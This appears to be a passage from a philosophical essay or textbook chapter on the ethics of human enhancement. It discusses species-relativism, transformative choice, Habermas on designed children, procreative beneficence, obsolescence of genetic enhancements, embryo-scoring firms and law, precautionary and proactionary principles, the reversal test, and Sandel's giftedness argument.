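The philosopher Nicholas Agar has a more general objection. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues against radical enhancement on the basis of what he calls *species-relativism*, the view that what is worth having depends partly on what kind of being one is. He has no quarrel with moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to the present human range. A blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), sets out his reasoning in steps:

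1. Humans should pursue what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what does not.
2. Experiences and ways of living that members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who do not belong to the human species.
4. So it may create beings whose experiences and ways of living lack value for humans.
5. So humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

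The argument is only that these things *may* happen, and a possible loss doesn't usually settle a decision. Agar therefore appeals to the precautionary principle, under which even a small chance of a very bad outcome puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that anyone who uses the principle must specify which harms count, how strong the evidence must be and what should follow, which Agar's opening chapters leave unclear.

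Agar sees no evidence that posthumans would share human values, relationships or culture. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, agrees, and notes that humans are closely related to chimpanzees, yet few humans take much joy in picking lice out of each other's hair. Agar also fears what posthumans might do with their power over everyone else, but species-relativism would be an objection even if they did no harm.

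*Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* explains that Agar is concerned with what makes a person's continued existence valuable, whether or not the same individual persists, so his argument doesn't depend on numerical identity. According to a review of his later book *Truly Human Enhancement*, he illustrates this with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people, who keep all their personal memories but now have the aliens' values. If memory were enough for survival, the victims would have survived, yet hardly anyone would want to become one.

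Nadia's pill combines a change Agar could welcome with one he would resist. Some people have extraordinary memories, so doubling an ordinary one might leave her within the human range and could count as moderate enhancement. The effect on her family life is more like what happens in the film, on a smaller scale. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), Agar says that people can be justified in rejecting the authority of an enhanced judge who looks down on their deepest commitments, such as love for a spouse or a lifelong passion for Jane Austen. The present Nadia doesn't have to agree if the later Nadia would say that she had once cared too much about her family.

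The letter also suggests an answer to Bostrom's comparison with growing up. Whether a child chooses well depends partly on what the adult will know, because the child will become that adult. People who don't expect radical enhancement have no such future self to consider. Bostrom says that if humans normally matured into posthumans, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune. Agar can agree, and add that humans don't normally do this. Agar's point shows that refusing enhancement can be reasonable, but not that everyone should refuse it. By his own account, someone who does expect to be enhanced should consider what the enhanced self will know.

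Bostrom had already replied to an earlier version of Agar's view in one of the two letters published as *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (Hughes and Bostrom 2007). He supposes, for the sake of argument, that values depend on human dispositions, and argues that only posthumans can fully realise some human values. Agar, for example, wants to eliminate horrible diseases. If medicine eliminated every lethal disease and other causes of death stayed the same, Bostrom says, people would live for about a thousand years on average. That is a posthuman lifespan, and people would reach it by pursuing something ordinary humans already want. The reply is more convincing for health than for Nadia's pill, because it is hard to name a value of hers that caring less about her family would fulfil.

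Others question whether being human gives anyone a reason to stay human. Falao (2016), in *From Humanity to Posthumanity*, calls Agar's argument circular because being human doesn't oblige people to remain human. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, recounts a similar exchange about death. Samuel Scheffler argued that people should embrace mortality, and Niko Kolodny asked why people shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human", even if an endless life would not be a human one.

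Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, considers a more modest version of Agar's position, in which people should have some preference for the values in their present way of life even when enhancement promises significant goods. This version avoids the charge of circularity, since Nadia can treasure her marriage because it is hers and valuable, whatever her species. But such a preference can be outweighed. Agar (2025), in *How going to space changes the debate about radical human enhancement*, partly retracts his earlier claims and says that radical enhancement may be essential for humans who settle in space, even if it is imprudent and immoral for those who stay on Earth.

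### Whether small steps make a difference

The sociologist James Hughes, one of four transhumanists whom Agar criticised in *Humanity's End*, thinks the argument depends on a sharp break that will never come. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, lists fire, glasses, vaccines, cochlear implants and antidepressants, all of which changed what human bodies can do without producing a new species with separate interests. He considers any boundary between human and posthuman arbitrary. In his example, a woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia, and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, is "still someone's daughter", and she still votes, loves her family and grieves.

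DeGrazia also doubts that the species boundary matters much. According to Bronstein, Agar defines a species as a group whose members are normally able and willing to reproduce with one another. DeGrazia imagines people with an extra, artificial chromosome who could have fertile children only with others like themselves. They would count as a new species by that definition, but he thinks they would still be human in any sense that could matter morally.

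These are good reasons not to rest an argument on species membership, but they don't show that a long series of small changes is harmless. A child doesn't become an adult on any single day, yet a six-year-old and a thirty-year-old want very different things. Hughes's example is reassuring largely because the woman still loves her family, which is what Nadia's pill would weaken. In his 2007 letter, Hughes himself asked whether it would be acceptable for some posthumans to remove all fellow-feeling for ordinary humans. He concluded that the need to preserve solidarity will limit the freedom transhumanists can allow.

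Suppose Nadia can take the pill as a yearly dose, and each dose removes 5 per cent of her remaining attachment. She would refuse to lose half of it at once, but losing 5 per cent seems worth it for the improvement in her memory, and each year she agrees again. After fourteen doses she has lost more than half of her original attachment, though she never agreed to lose that much. The yearly decision was supposed to let her stop in time, but each year the person deciding cares a little less about what she is losing.

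Going slowly does give Nadia's husband and children time to adjust, and it lets her stop if the drug does something unexpected. To protect her values as well, she would have to compare herself with how she was before the first dose, perhaps by writing down how much change she would accept and asking her husband to hold her to it. The later Nadia might then ask why she should keep to that limit. In *Human Identity and Bioethics*, DeGrazia raises a similar question about a patient who no longer remembers making her earlier plans and doesn't care about them, though Nadia would at least remember making hers, and why.

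Falao suggests that Agar could accept gradual enhancement over many generations. Each generation would grow up with slightly different commitments, so nobody would have to watch their own fade. That removes the objection based on love for a particular spouse, but not the worry that the process might end with beings whose lives have nothing that present humans value. *Weak transhumanism* proposes moderate enhancement instead of radical enhancement, and warns that radically enhanced people might find their earlier experiences and achievements boring and irrelevant, which would split their identity into a before and an after.

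### Choosing with values that the choice will change

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a problem even for people who have no objection to changing themselves. She calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have known without having it and also changes what they want. Her best-known example is having a first child. The usual advice about rational choice is to estimate how good each outcome would be, allow for how likely it is, and choose the best option. Before a transformative experience, people can't properly estimate how good an outcome would be because they don't know what it will be like for them. They also have to decide whether to judge it by the values they have now or by those they will have afterwards.

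Invented scores show how much this can matter. Suppose Nadia now rates the better memory at plus 20 and the weaker attachment at minus 50, which makes the pill a loss of 30. After taking it, she would rate the memory at plus 40, because she would use it constantly, and the weaker attachment at only minus 5, which makes the pill a gain of 35. Averaging the two results gives a gain of 2.5, but this is justified only if both sets of values deserve equal weight, which is in dispute.

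The later Nadia seems to have one advantage, since she has lived both ways. Bostrom reasons similarly about old age, saying that a mentally intact 90-year-old is a better judge than a 20-year-old of whether another year of life would be good for her. But growing old doesn't usually remove the concerns someone needs in order to judge, whereas the pill would weaken Nadia's concern for her family. In his 2007 letter, Bostrom accepts that there may be no reason to defer to a posthuman who is highly intelligent but lacks some sensitivity to value. The later Nadia might lack that sensitivity when she judges matters involving her family.

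Blackford thinks it plausible that people can only choose by their present desires and values. If Nadia puts her family first, she should refuse. He adds that most people's values include some openness to change, which often lets them avoid the problem in everyday life. He doubts this openness is enough for something as unprecedented as radical enhancement, and sees that as a reason to proceed in small steps.

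Paul's problem is also a problem for DeGrazia, who would allow people to change even their core traits if they autonomously identify with the change. *Identification with Change* argues that people are unlikely to be able to do this for at least some transformations, so many core traits will be inviolable "in practice, if not in principle". The objection is strongest for abilities that no human has ever had. Nadia, by contrast, knows roughly what she would be getting, since she has felt affection fade before and has friends she doesn't much miss.

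She could also use a test from the philosopher David Lewis, which Bostrom cites in his letter. Roughly, something is a value for a person if she would want to want it when thinking clearly and perfectly acquainted with it. Nadia probably doesn't want to want her family less, while the man with the violent father may well want to stop wanting his father's approval. Paul suggests asking whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like, whatever it turns out to be. That may suit someone who lives alone, but Nadia's husband and children would also have to live with the result.

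The decision would be easier if the effect wore off, as with the drug that removes the wish to stop taking it. Nadia would have her old attachments back and could judge the change from experience, by her own values. Kramer's patients had already stopped taking Prozac when they praised it, so their reports are harder to dismiss. Radical enhancement would be much harder to try out this way. Bostrom expects posthumans to have thoughts and feelings that ordinary humans cannot, so someone who came back from that state would no longer understand much of what she had given up.

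## Choosing traits for a child

Nadia could compare the pill with what she already cared about and refuse it, but an embryo can't, and the most powerful genetic methods work only on embryos. Sparrow (2019) explains in *Yesterday's child* that editing an adult's genes directly alters only the cells that the new gene enters, while a change made in an early embryo can affect the whole body as it develops. He concludes that meaningful genetic enhancement will probably require editing embryos. If he is right, other people will have to choose the new traits for the person who gets them.

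The transhumanist argument has a gap here, since a child whose parents picked her traits has not created herself. The right Sandberg defends covers only adults, so parents have to appeal to something else, such as their own reproductive freedom or the child's good. Reproductive freedom may be a reason for the state to leave parents alone, but it doesn't give the child any choice over her traits.

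### Habermas on authorship

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues in *The Future of Human Nature* that genetic enhancement could damage a child's ability to see her life as her own. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. To regard themselves as free, people must be able to see themselves as the authors of their own lives, however much their upbringing has shaped them.
2. For that they need a starting point that came before their upbringing and that nobody planned. The chance mixing of genes at conception supplies it.
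3. Parents who enhance an embryo replace some of that chance with their own intentions, which later become expectations of the child.
4. A child can argue with her upbringing and eventually reject it, but she can't argue with her genes or reverse the decision.
5. So a child who dislikes her parents' plan may be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life.
6. Her relation to them also stays unequal for good. Children normally outgrow their dependence on their parents, but a designed person can never change places with her designer.

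Habermas makes an exception for therapy. According to *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (Pugh, 2014), Habermas thinks parents may presume a child's consent to a change that prevents an extreme evil, because anyone would want to avoid it. They may not presume consent to a trait they merely value.

Suppose Clara's parents chose genes that favour musical talent, and Clara hates the violin. Her friend Ruth has no special talent, but Ruth's father made her practise the violin for two hours a day. At sixteen, Ruth can tell her father that he was wrong, and he can give his reasons or apologise. Clara can refuse to play too, but she will still have a talent that her parents gave her for a purpose. Habermas accepts that many children would be glad of what their parents chose, but he objects that nobody can rule out a child reacting as Clara does.

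Bostrom replies that Clara would have as much choice over her life as if chance had picked her genes, since she wouldn't have chosen them in that case either. She might even have more choice than other people, because health, talent and self-control usually add more options than they remove. Bostrom also recalls that critics in the 1970s predicted severe psychological damage to children who learned they came from a test tube, and that the prediction proved entirely false.

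This reply deals well with the idea that designed children would have fewer options. Pugh points out that it partly misses Habermas's concern, because extra options don't help someone who feels unable to refuse one of them. His better objection is about the exception for therapy. Curing a genetic disease in an embryo also replaces chance with a parent's decision, so if people need an unplanned starting point, the cured child has lost hers as well. Habermas could answer that therapy imposes no values on the child. But health is itself a value, and people disagree about what it includes. Some deaf parents, for example, don't regard deafness as an affliction. Pugh adds that a mother's diet and health already affect her child before birth.

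Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, defends Habermas against critics who accuse him of believing that genes fix a person's character. On Wienmeister's reading, Habermas is asking how people want to understand themselves, not predicting what edited genes will do to children, and studies of genes or child psychology can't settle that question. This reading clears Habermas of the charge, but it also makes his argument harder to use against parents who understand themselves differently.

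Bostrom says less about the unequal relationship. The philosopher Hans Jonas feared that genetic planning would put the living in bondage to the dead. Bostrom answers that later generations will have better technology than their ancestors, and could use it to become less intelligent or less healthy if they preferred. But giving up an ability is easier than gaining a different one. If Clara wishes her parents had chosen a gift for mathematics, she probably can't acquire it as an adult. A woman who was musical by chance would be just as unable to change this, but unlike Clara, she would have no one to blame.

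Parents can't fully escape that blame by declining to choose, because once a safe method exists, leaving a child's genes to chance is also a decision they make for her. Savulescu, in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, says that at 55 he would be deeply grateful if his parents had edited his genes to give him twenty more healthy years, and would resent it if they could have done so and hadn't.

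### The best child and the open future

Savulescu defends choosing for a child by appealing to the child's good. In 2001 he proposed the principle of *procreative beneficence*, under which parents should select, from the children they could have, one whose life they expect to go at least as well as any other's. His asthma case is an easy application of this principle. Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children*, restate it as a "significant moral reason" to select the child who can expect the most well-being. That wording partly answers Sparrow (2007), who had accused Savulescu of confusing reasons with obligations in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*. Parents can have a reason to want the best for a child without having a duty to produce the best child possible.

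The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a *right to an open future*. A child can't yet use some rights, such as the right to choose a career or a religion, so adults must hold them in trust until she can. Parents violate these rights in advance if they close off her options while she is young. *Is selecting better than modifying?* reports his rule that irreversible decisions should wait until the child is mature enough to make them.

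Both principles support giving a child resistance to a serious infection. Procreative beneficence favours it because it improves the child's prospects. Feinberg's rule about waiting seems to count against it, but the rule is meant to keep the child's future open, and an early death from the infection would end that future. Resistance also avoids most of Habermas's worry, since parents rarely expect a child to lead a particular kind of life because of it.

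General intelligence is less straightforward. Savulescu used it as a main example in 2001 and argued that society should allow parents to select for it even if inequality grew. His principle requires evidence that more intelligent people have better lives, which is less obvious than the benefit of avoiding an infection. Selecting for intelligence fits an open future fairly well, because a very clever child can still become a gardener, while a child who struggles to read will find it hard to become a judge. The danger is that parents who paid for a clever child may not accept her becoming a gardener. Feinberg's right to an open future would rule out forcing her into law school, but not the selection itself.

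If a company could score embryos for religious temperament, the tendency to feel awe and find comfort in worship, a devout couple might want a high score and an atheist couple a low one. Under procreative beneficence, parents consider only how well the child's life is likely to go. If believers turned out to be happier in the town where both couples live, the atheists would have a moral reason to pick the embryo inclined to faith. Savulescu could reply that a child's happiness also depends on getting on with her parents. Even so, it is odd for a survey of happiness to decide which embryo a couple should pick.

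Feinberg developed his idea around *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to keep their children out of compulsory schooling that they thought threatened their way of life. *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth* explains that Feinberg thought the parents were severely limiting their children's lives and careers. He had more sympathy with a separate opinion in which Justice White stressed the state's interest in preparing children for lives they might choose later.

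The devout couple are choosing a temperament, which does not determine their child's religion, so they are not simply doing the same thing at an earlier stage. A child who is prone to awe might become an astronomer. *Genetic modification and genetic determinism* argues that changing a child's genes closes her future only if genes largely determine how she turns out. That assumption is reasonable for some single-gene conditions. The same paper discusses Dena Davis's example of deaf parents who choose a gene that will make their child deaf, which would make it hard for the child to take a full part in hearing culture. The assumption is much less reasonable for religion.

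Feinberg's right also has a problem that better genetics wouldn't solve. He wanted parents to follow a child's natural tendencies and keep her options open relative to them. That advice works for a child who already exists, but here the parents are deciding what those tendencies will be. Every embryo has some temperament, and one left to chance would incline the child just as much as one her parents chose. A critic can still object that the couple are trying to settle the question for her, but that objection is about their intentions, so it returns to Habermas's argument.

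Whether the child can object also depends on the method. If the couple edit an embryo, the child can say that she would otherwise have had a different temperament. If they select among embryos, a different choice would have produced a different child, so it is hard for her to claim that they took anything from her.

### Enhancements that go out of date

Sparrow's own objection is that each generation's enhancements would become obsolete. Genetic enhancement isn't feasible yet, so he thinks the debate is urgent only if we assume the technology will improve quickly. If it does, children conceived in 2040 will have better enhancements than those conceived in 2035. People can replace an old device or learn a new skill, but they can't redo a change that had to be made in the embryo, so every enhanced person would eventually become "yesterday's child".

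How far an enhanced child falls behind younger people depends heavily on how fast editing improves. Suppose the gain from editing some ability grows by one point a year, starting from zero in 2035, so that Maya, born in 2040, gains 5 points. People who are 22 when she is 25 have gained 8. People who are 22 when she is 40 have gained 23, which puts her 18 points behind them. At a tenth of that speed, she would be less than two points behind at 40 and might never notice. In both cases she still has everything her parents gave her, and is better off in that respect than someone with no enhancement.

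Sparrow expects employers to want people like Maya for a few years and then prefer younger applicants. Her parents might love her and still feel that the project they began had failed. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), he had called the competition between age groups an "enhanced rat race". Parents would also never find a good time to conceive, since waiting another year would always mean better genes for the child. He accepts that this is speculative and that people adjust remarkably well to what they can't change.

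His more ambitious claim is that humans would become more like products, as Habermas feared, once each generation had a place on a scale of improvement. He argues that only things someone makes or uses can become obsolete, and only if later versions are better on some scale. The change would affect everyone, including unenhanced people, because their genes would be obsolete first.

In a set of commentaries on the paper, Savulescu replies that computers, phones and education also improve quickly, and asks why genes should be special. Sparrow answers that people can retrain but can't update their genes, and that they regard their genes as more fully part of themselves. Savulescu is more persuasive on the value of what Maya received. Suppose editing could extend her life from 80 years to 160, and children born ten years later could live to 320. She would have good reason to be furious if a government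 had refused her the extra 80 years to spare her the comparison with those children.

He also suggests that a law against freezing embryos for long periods could prevent some of the regret. If parents could freeze an embryo for ten years before editing it, a child whose parents hadn't waited could complain that waiting would have given them a better enhancement. The law would remove that complaint, because parents who waited would use a different egg and sperm and have a different child. But it wouldn't help Maya at work, since she would still be competing with people born later.

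Savulescu reports several other replies. Schaefer doubts that progress would be so rapid. Riddle and Butler argue that a trait can be obsolete for some purpose but a person can't be, because people don't exist to serve a purpose that others set. Frank and Klincewicz propose legal and economic measures to keep people equal, and Gray and Gorin suggest a tax on enhancement. Benston, by contrast, thinks obsolescence could be so bad that many people would sue, saying they should never have been born.

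Riddle and Butler have the best answer to the claim about products. Sparrow says in a footnote that people would keep their own ends and would resemble manufactured things only as a type, a much weaker conclusion than the word "obsolete" suggests. The problem of work remains, but tax or employment law could reduce it without banning the enhancement.

### What companies sell and what the law allows

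Parents can already buy embryo scores for some of these traits. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, uses the slogan "have your best baby", which is close to Savulescu's principle. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026), the company says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, hair and eye colour, and intelligence. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Peter Thiel's investment fund backs the company and that scientific organisations question the accuracy of its predictions. Herasight, an American firm launched in 2025, also scores embryos for IQ.

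Tests for an extra chromosome or a single faulty gene are well established. Scores for intelligence add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, says that professional organisations have called companies' promises about these scores premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. Even an accurate score would only let parents choose among the embryos they have.

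Editing could go further, and a few companies are pursuing it. Preventive, based in San Francisco, announced in autumn 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. Manhattan Genomics started the same year. Both said they wanted to prevent serious inherited disease, and neither was offering edited embryos to parents. The only well-known precedent is He Jiankui's experiment. *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019) says critics condemned it because it was risky and unnecessary, consent was poor, and there was no oversight.

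The law in most places treats selection and editing differently.

| Country | Choosing embryos by a score for intelligence | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal law forbids it | Blocked in practice: since late 2015, Congress has used yearly spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering such trials |
| United Kingdom | Clinics may not test for it; the law limits embryo testing to a few purposes, mainly serious inherited conditions | Illegal |
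| Germany | Illegal; since 2011 the law has allowed testing only for a high risk of serious hereditary disease, stillbirth or miscarriage | Illegal |

When Habermas wrote his book, Germans were still arguing about whether to allow any embryo testing. In Britain the argument is now about what parents may do with the results. In *Embryo testing*, Ilic (2026) observes that technology reveals more about embryos than is clinically useful, and asks where to draw the line. In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported that some British patients had got around the ban that applies to clinics by using data-protection law to obtain their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it abroad for scoring.

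## How much risk is improvement worth?

Laws like Britain's ban on edited embryos stop people from using a technology before anyone knows how well it works. Transhumanists object that waiting also does harm, because people keep dying of diseases and living with limits that the technology might have removed. Each side has a rule for deciding what to do before the evidence is available.

### Precaution and its rival

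The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak one. It applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and it forbids governments to use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delaying cost-effective protection. The Wingspread Declaration, drawn up by a group of scientists and campaigners in the late 1990s, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

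Max More's alternative grew out of a 2004 summit held by the Extropy Institute. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) has ten components, including these:

- The freedom to innovate is valuable, so anyone who proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof.
- Decision makers must count what people would lose without the technology as well as the harm it might do.
- Known threats to health come before hypothetical ones, and natural risks count as much as technological ones.
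- Decision makers may consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both severe and reasonably likely, and the restriction must be in proportion to it.
- Irreversible harms take priority over temporary ones, and immediate threats over distant ones.
- Decision makers must arrange in advance to look at the decision again.

More's main complaint is that people who apply the precautionary principle imagine the worst that could happen if they act and assume nothing bad will happen if they don't. He thinks earlier generations who followed it consistently would have gone without chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. This criticism is fair to the strong form of the principle but less fair to the Rio version, which already limits precautions to cost-effective ones.

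Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, describe a choice between fixing problems along the way and resolving them before acting. They add that people's preferences probably depend on what they stand to gain or lose. For example, a company that profits from drilling for fuel has less reason to wait than the neighbours who drink the water.

### A first trial in healthy adults

Suppose a company wants to test a somatic gene therapy for memory on twenty healthy adults. The therapy worked well in mice, but nobody can switch it off afterwards, and some researchers suspect that it causes epilepsy years later. They put the chance that they are right at 1 in 5. If they are, about half the volunteers would develop epilepsy, so on average the trial would cause two cases (20 × 1/5 × 1/2). A three-year study in monkeys beforehand would settle the question.

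| Rule | What it requires | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strong precaution | The company must show that the therapy is safe | No trial |
| Weak precaution | Uncertainty about the epilepsy is no excuse for skipping affordable protection | Monkey study first, then a closely monitored trial |
| Proactionary principle | Those who want the delay must show that it is worth what it costs | A small monitored trial now, unless the monkey study is worth three years |

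The company can never satisfy the strong rule, because only a trial in humans could show that the therapy is safe for humans. The other two rules are similar in that both would eventually allow the trial and have doctors watch the volunteers carefully. They differ over who must justify the three-year delay and how much the delay itself counts as a harm.

If the therapy treated dementia, a three-year delay would matter enormously because many patients would die waiting, but healthy people waiting for a better memory still have their ordinary one. More's ranking of threats also counts against the company here, because epilepsy is a serious illness and an ordinary memory isn't an illness. A regulator who followed the proactionary principle could therefore still order the monkey study. The principle supports new treatments more strongly than it supports enhancements, although More wrote it partly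 to defend both.

None of More's ten components requires the consent of the people at risk. That makes little difference in this trial, because twenty informed adults would bear nearly all the danger.

### The reversal test

Some critics think enhancement would be bad even if it were medically safe. They fear, for example, that more intelligent people would get bored sooner or invent deadlier weapons. Bostrom and Ord suspect in *The Reversal Test* (2006) that many of these judgments come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

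Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with the more reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with the less reliable supply, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. Bostrom and Ord accept that any single study like this might have another explanation, but they think the evidence as a whole points to a widespread status quo bias.

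To find out whether the bias is affecting someone's view of enhancement, they propose the *reversal test*:

1. Someone claims that safely raising a trait, such as intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would have good consequences.
3. If the answer is no, the person believes that a small change in either direction would make things worse.
4. A trait can take many different levels, and few of them can be better than all the levels nearby. It would be a surprising coincidence if the present level happened to be one of those few.
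5. So the person owes an explanation of why the present level is best. If none is available, status quo bias is a likely reason for the original judgment.

The President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the test to its own position. Its report *Beyond Therapy* raised doubts about much longer lives, then asked whether people should undo some of the past century's gains in lifespan. The council answered that it would not favour shorter lives, but did not regard the present lifespan as ideal either. Bostrom and Ord complain that it then dropped the subject without explaining why longer lives would be worse.

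The test only requires people to explain why a trait should stay as it is, and sometimes they can. If everyone became four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, cars and doorways for no obvious benefit. Such *transition costs* can justify leaving a trait alone even if its present level isn't ideal. Bostrom and Ord think they are a weak objection to higher intelligence. Schools might have to rewrite their courses, but they do that anyway, and the benefit would be permanent after a one-time disruption.

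Risk is a more serious objection. If a change might make things a little better or much worse, it is prudent to do nothing. Bostrom and Ord reply that unforeseen effects could also be good. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or medicine. The example is effective but may be too favorable, because the people telling the story are the ones for whom the change turned out well. A better reply is that greater intelligence would also help people deal with other dangers, such as pandemics, so refusing it is risky as well.

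### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to deal with transition costs and risk together. In their thought experiment, a chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply. It will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to cancel the damage. Bostrom and Ord say that people should surely take it.

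Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will slowly recover from the brain damage and keep the benefit of the therapy, so they will end up more intelligent than anyone was at the start. It would be absurd for them to prevent this by poisoning the water themselves.

Suppose a chemical in the water lowers everyone's IQ by ten points and a therapy raises it by ten. When the chemical disappears, everyone is ten points above the original level. Anyone who refuses to put the chemical back accepts that result, which is the same one the therapy would have produced if the water had never been polluted. Under the *double reversal test*, if it was right to take the therapy and would be wrong to undo its effect later, there is a strong case for taking it even without the pollution. Someone who judges that putting the chemical back would be wrong has already weighed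 the possible problems of a cleverer population, such as boredom among the most intelligent and the need for new school courses.

The test works well against the claim that a higher level of intelligence would itself be bad, but it does less to justify the first attempt to reach that level. By the time the chemical disappears, everyone has lived with the therapy for years and doctors know its long-term effects. The company with the memory therapy only has data from mice. Bostrom and Ord avoid this difficulty by stipulating that the therapy is safe, but volunteers in a first trial can't assume that.

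Another objection extends the modest preference for present values that Davies considered on Agar's behalf. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar preference for valuable things that already exist. Parents wouldn't exchange their child for a more gifted one or a less gifted one. They can refuse both without believing that her talents happen to be at the best possible level, so they have an answer to the reversal test.

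This helps a critic of enhancement more when the change would replace something people treasure. It gives Nadia a good reason to refuse her pill, but a poor one to refuse a few extra points on a memory test, since hardly anyone treasures their present score. Very large changes are more likely to replace something people treasure, and the reversal test is also weaker for such changes. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a best point than a narrow one. Their argument therefore supports moderate enhancement much better than the radical kind that many transhumanists hope for.

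### Why evolution has not already done it

People who worry about risk often feel that nature knows best. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, see some truth in this. Doctors often fail to repair the human body, and improving a healthy one ought to be harder. They suggest asking of every proposed enhancement why, if it would be so good, people haven't already evolved it. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and describe three kinds of answer.

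The first is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. For a hunter-gatherer who was often short of food, the benefits of more mental energy might not have justified the extra calories. Someone with a full fridge has those calories to spare and might want to burn them.

Evolution also favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which isn't always what people want. Contraceptive pills, for example, defeat the purpose for which the reproductive system evolved, but people take them because they have other purposes. Bostrom and Sandberg make the same argument about a treatment that would raise people's usual level of happiness. Anxiety and jealousy may have helped our ancestors reproduce, but that is no reason to want them.

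Finally, evolution can't make some improvements. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause sickle-cell disease. Where malaria is common, it would be best for everyone to have exactly one copy. Natural selection can't bring that about, because when both parents have one copy, each child has a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting two. Parents who screened their embryos could avoid this.

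A good answer removes one reason to expect failure, but researchers still have to test the treatment. If nobody can find an answer, Bostrom and Sandberg advise great caution, since the change probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed.

The result for the memory therapy is mixed. Perhaps people didn't evolve better memories because storing more information takes energy. If so, the therapy looks promising. But perhaps forgetting is useful because discarding details makes it easier to see patterns, which would be as true now as it was in the Stone Age. When plausible explanations conflict, Bostrom and Sandberg recommend weighing their probabilities or looking for more evidence. The researchers could test whether the volunteers remember more and whether they get worse at drawing general conclusions.

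Eliezer Yudkowsky, a transhumanist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic about altering the brain. He argues that each part of the brain evolved to work with all the other parts as they are. One of his examples is Williams syndrome, which is caused by a missing small region of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome are extremely sociable and often talk fluently, but have great trouble with shapes and arithmetic. One possible explanation is that the back of their cortex is smaller than usual while the front is not, so signals from the front dominate. Yudkowsky thinks that enlarging the human frontal cortex further could upset a balance of this kind just as easily as it could make people more intelligent, which is what someone might expect from comparing humans with chimpanzees.

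He also expects the danger to grow with each change. The first change may work because the brain can tolerate a little disturbance, and the sixth may fail because the first five have used up that tolerance. Some kinds of madness might take years to appear, and people whose goals shifted slightly with each step might not notice. This is like Nadia's yearly dose, except that she knew what the pill would do to her.

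Yudkowsky still wants people to become more intelligent. His warning applies mainly to changes that take the brain outside the range in which it evolved. A gene variant that millions of healthy people already carry is much less worrying, though a person with hundreds of such variants at once might be unlike anyone who has ever lived.

### Giftedness and repugnance

The political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement more than to its dangers. In his 2004 essay "The Case against Perfection", he argues that people should appreciate their talents as gifts, which they didn't make and can't fully control. Parents in particular should be "open to the unbidden", accepting qualities they didn't choose in a child. He also fears that enhancement would weaken solidarity. People who know they were lucky have a reason to share with those who weren't. If everyone could choose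 their talents, the successful might think they deserved their success and blame the rest for failing to enhance themselves.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that Sandel may pass the reversal test. He would apparently accept parents having less influence over their children than they do now, since he also dislikes the way some parents drive their children at sport and school. The charge of status quo bias therefore doesn't work against him. In his essay on posthuman dignity, Bostrom also replies that nature's gifts include cancer and dementia, which people are right to refuse. Sandel can agree because he accepts medicine. Bostrom would need an example that isn't a disease, such as the ordinary decline in memory after sixty, and it is hard to see what anyone would lose by refusing that gift.

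The argument about solidarity doesn't depend on calling anything a gift. But choosing one's talents would not remove luck. Clara did nothing to earn the musical ability her parents selected for her, and an adult who buys a better memory may have inherited the money. Still, Sandel has reason to doubt that successful people would remember their luck.

Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, appeals to a more basic reaction. In a 1997 essay against human cloning, he argued that repugnance can express a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. Incest and cannibalism horrify most people, and they don't think their horror is mistaken just because they can't give an argument for it. Kass admits that repugnance isn't itself an argument and that people have got over some past repugnances.

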